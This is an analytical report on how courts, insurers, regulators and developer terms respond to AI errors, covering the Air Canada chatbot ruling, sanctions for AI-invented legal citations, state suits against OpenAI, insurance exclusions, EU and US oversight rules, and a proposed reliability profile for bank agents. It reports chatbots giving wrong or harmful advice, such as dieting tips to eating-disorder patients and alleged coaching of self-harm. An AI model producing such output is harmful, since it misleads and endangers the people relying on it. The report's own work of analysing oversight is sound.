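The hospital can also wait too long to adopt AI. Suppose a different AI makes 1,000 errors where the radiologists make 1,200, and saves $100,000 a year. If the hospital's insurer covers the radiologists' errors but not the AI's, and charges the same premium either way, the hospital would have to pay about $200,000 in AI claims itself. That is more than the AI saves, so the hospital would turn it down, even though it would spare 200 patients a wrong reading.

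### What courts have made deployers pay

In the best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees (in Canadian dollars). Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel and refused a refund.

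Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website". The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

The legal test was whether Air Canada took reasonable care to make its statements accurate, so the ruling did not make the airline liable for every error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company with good test records might have won. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, considers the decision an incremental development of the law on automated tools.

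Awards of this size are unlikely to stop a company from using a chatbot. If each conversation saves an airline $5 in staff time, the airline still saves money unless more than about one conversation in 160 leads to an $812 award, and few passengers would spend over a year pursuing $650. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Some courts have begun to punish lawyers more severely for invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 fine in June 2023. In May 2025, two law firms had to pay about $31,100 in *Lacey v. State Farm*. Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama federal judge decided that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers and removed three attorneys from the case. These are prominent cases, so they don't show the typical penalty.

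A rough calculation supports the Alabama judge. Suppose that 13% of unchecked filings contain a fake citation, as the best GPT-4o model's error rate would imply, and that courts catch one in ten of those. The expected cost of not checking is then $65 per filing if the fine is $5,000, and $404 if it is $31,100. If checking takes half an hour of a lawyer's time, worth $150, it is worthwhile only if the fine exceeds about $11,500 or the lawyer also fears losing clients or a licence. Lawyers can avoid these penalties by checking AI's work, so the penalties give them little reason to stop using it.

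The largest public cases are against a developer, OpenAI. Eight US states sued it in separate state courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that it broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In a fuller statement, it said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would work with experts on further safeguards (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, alleging among other things that OpenAI misrepresented how safe and reliable its products are (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

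Where these claims rest on deception, the states have to show a gap between what OpenAI said about ChatGPT and how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI could close that gap by making ChatGPT more reliable or by promising less. A win for the states might therefore lead to more warnings but not fewer errors, unless the settlement or judgment also required changes to the product.

### Insurance against AI errors

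Until recently, most business insurance covered losses from AI by default, because the policies didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers are now excluding such losses because they have little loss history from which to set a price, and because one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

The second problem, that many claims could arrive at once, would remain even if insurers knew the average error rate exactly. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million AI claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never see more than 20 in a year. If all the hospitals use one model, and a single flaw would affect them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but in one year in a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion.

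In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Its *Exclusion* (2025) for product liability removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include any model "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". Some insurers have written broader exclusions. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes one from W. R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI.

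This wording does not mention accuracy, so a company loses cover on the same terms whether its model errs once in ten cases or once in a million. Choosing the more accurate model therefore gains the company nothing under the exclusion.

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use the ISO forms or their own versions. By mid-2026 a review had found 2,369 records of such exclusions across 49 states. But these are regulatory filings, which allow an insurer to use an exclusion and don't show how many policies contain it. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) quotes a lawyer who expected that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions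 until policies came up for renewal. In September most insurers' policies still contained no wording about AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

The ISO forms pose less risk to hospitals than to manufacturers, because claims over misread scans normally fall under malpractice insurance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as those for cyber losses or professional errors, may still cover some AI losses.

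A few firms sell cover specifically for AI errors. Testudo, a start-up working through the Lloyd's of London market, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. It covers customers' financial losses from wrong output and injuries to people who relied on it. Testudo promised not to put buyers through "invasive, time-consuming audits", so the policy is easier to buy, but the insurer learns little about how reliable a buyer's system is. Under a policy launched in 2025, Armilla, another Lloyd's firm, assesses a model first and pays for losses if the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. That gives companies a reason to measure reliability, though the policy would not pay out for a model that performed poorly in the assessment and got no worse.

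Few businesses seem to have such policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, says that most companies have not bought one and that many have lost AI cover without knowing it, though she has a commercial interest in saying so (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton, 2026). As of August, no state-licensed insurer offered a replacement for the cover that the exclusions remove, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). If Kenneally is right, the exclusions do not yet restrain deployment much, because a company that doesn't know it has lost cover has no reason to hold back.

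### Europe's duties on accuracy and oversight

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law that sets accuracy requirements for AI in many fields at once. Article 15 requires that high-risk systems "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently" throughout their lives. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not give a figure for an appropriate level, but has the European Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Lawyers and engineers also use words such as "robustness" differently, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the two uses.

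Under *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Awareness is weak protection, because reviewers who have been warned and trained still often accept wrong advice. For some systems that identify people by face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

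Regulators could check for human oversight by using a checklist of features, such as a stop button, or by measuring whether the overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes these two ends of a range of methods and notes that measurement takes far more resources. A hospital could pass the checklist even if its reviewers miss too many errors to provide effective oversight.

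Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed both through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that would help providers comply were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice among these uses, and *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the leasing trade body Leaseurope, includes judging people's creditworthiness. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

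Most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin will be exempt unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. A company whose system might fail the accuracy test therefore has a reason to release it before the duties begin and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it more reliable.

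### US rules on devices and insurance decisions

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15, but its medical device law covers the hospital's scan reader. Software that analyses a medical image is a device, and the maker usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. For most AI devices, the maker gets permission by showing that the device is equivalent to one already on sale. Where the technology differs, the maker must show that the new device is "as safe and effective as a legally marketed device". Because this test compares the AI with another device, it doesn't show whether the AI performs better than the hospital's own radiologists. Since late 2022 the law has also let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, so that a maker can update its model within agreed limits without applying again.

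Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided the clinicians can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and are not meant to rely mainly on them. The exemption assumes that clinicians who can check the advice will do so. It does not cover image analysis.

The EU and the US both regulate AI largely by its maker's intended use. A scan reader is a medical device because its maker sells it to read scans. A general chatbot is mostly exempt from medical device rules if its developer says it is not for diagnosis, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The strictest requirements therefore apply to narrow systems, which also tend to have the best evidence of reliability.

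US health insurance rules mostly require a person to make or review a refusal. Under a California law in effect since January 2025, an AI tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or other qualified professional may judge medical necessity. Private Medicare plans must also have a suitable professional review such refusals. Neither rule sets a maximum error rate for the AI or the reviewer.

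A 2023 lawsuit illustrates how few wrong refusals an insurer may have to correct. Patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used a faulty algorithm to cut off care for elderly patients, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool did not make coverage decisions. The complaint calls the reversal rate an error rate, but patients who appeal probably have the strongest cases. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On these figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. If half of all the refusals were wrong, the insurer would have to correct about 18 of 5,000 errors.

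### A reliability certificate for bank agents

American banks have even less guidance on AI agents. In April 2026 federal regulators issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, but it does not cover generative AI or agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, proposes a way to fill this gap. Mike Hsu formerly ran the US agency that supervises national banks.

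A profile applies only to one agent as a particular bank has set it up. It records how much the agent does without approval, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. A loan agent, for example, might gather documents and fill in an application but pause for approval before each change to the bank's records. The profile lapses if the bank changes the model in a way that could alter its behaviour, or gives the agent more consequential powers. An agent that fails any minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance.

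| Level | Who produces the evidence | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2 | The bank tests the agent in its own systems | No critical control failed in our tests |
| 3 | A qualified outside assessor runs the tests | The same, confirmed by someone else |

The proposal deals with human approval better than the EU's wording does. To claim that a person approves every important action, a bank must show from its logs that reviewers take time, edit some of the agent's proposals and reject others. If they approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous under the profile, regardless of the bank's policy. Assessors may also plant harmless errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

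These profiles are voluntary, and banks and regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. Hsu and colleagues define reliability mainly as staying within set limits. An agent could always stay within those limits and still give mediocre advice, so a bank would need to test accuracy separately.

Hsu and colleagues say that adoption is slower than AI's capabilities warrant because outsiders can't easily assess agents. Their examples suggest that banks are not waiting for an outside assessment. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 staff. These examples don't show how much faster adoption would be with a shared standard for assessing agents.

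### What developers' own terms allow

Leading developers restrict high-stakes uses in their contracts, mostly by requiring a professional or human review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also ban automating high-stakes decisions without human review in fields such as medicine, law, insurance and credit. Google's policy of December 2024 requires human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in such fields.

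Anthropic's September 2025 policy is more specific about the review, requiring a qualified professional to check output for legal, medical, insurance and financial uses before it becomes final. For these uses, the business must also tell its customers that it uses AI. Both requirements apply only when the output goes to consumers, not when one business supplies another. None of the three policies requires the AI developer's customers to show that the system is accurate enough for the task.

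The rules have not stopped chatbots from discussing people's health. After reports that ChatGPT would no longer give medical advice, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, said its behaviour had not changed. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which can use people's medical records but, according to OpenAI, is not for diagnosis or treatment. The terms probably do more to assign blame than to limit use. If a clinic breaks them, the developer can cite the contract. *Moffatt* suggests that the clinic would find it harder to shift blame to its patients by telling them to check the answers.

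### Deployments that stopped and deployments that went ahead

Doubts about reliability have ended or interrupted several deployments. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting tips to people seeking help. In 2024 McDonald's ended a trial of AI order-taking at more than 100 drive-throughs after customers posted its mistakes online, although the company said it still expected to use voice ordering. Apple suspended AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025, after they put false headlines under the BBC's name, and brought them back later that year. Cruise lost its California permits after its 2023 pedestrian crash, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business.

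Publicity seems to have mattered more than court awards or insurance in the first three cases. The errors were easy to see and to trace to one organisation, and withdrawing the product cost little. A regulator forced a withdrawal only in Cruise's case, where it could take away a permit immediately. Errors are harder to spot when an AI wrongly refuses insurance claims or misreads scans, so they are less likely to create the same pressure.

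Far more deployments have gone ahead, often on narrower terms. Each week, for example, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 pieces of agent-written code that people have reviewed. OpenAI still sells ChatGPT while nine states sue the company. When Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers.

This comparison understates how much doubts about reliability hold AI back, because companies rarely announce that they rejected a system after a disappointing trial, and lists of withdrawn products don't include the hospitals that never bought the scan reader. Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations that face different liability or insurance rules, such as firms whose insurers adopted the 2026 exclusions at different times. For now, the known cases suggest that unreliability more often changes how organisations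 use AI than whether they use it.
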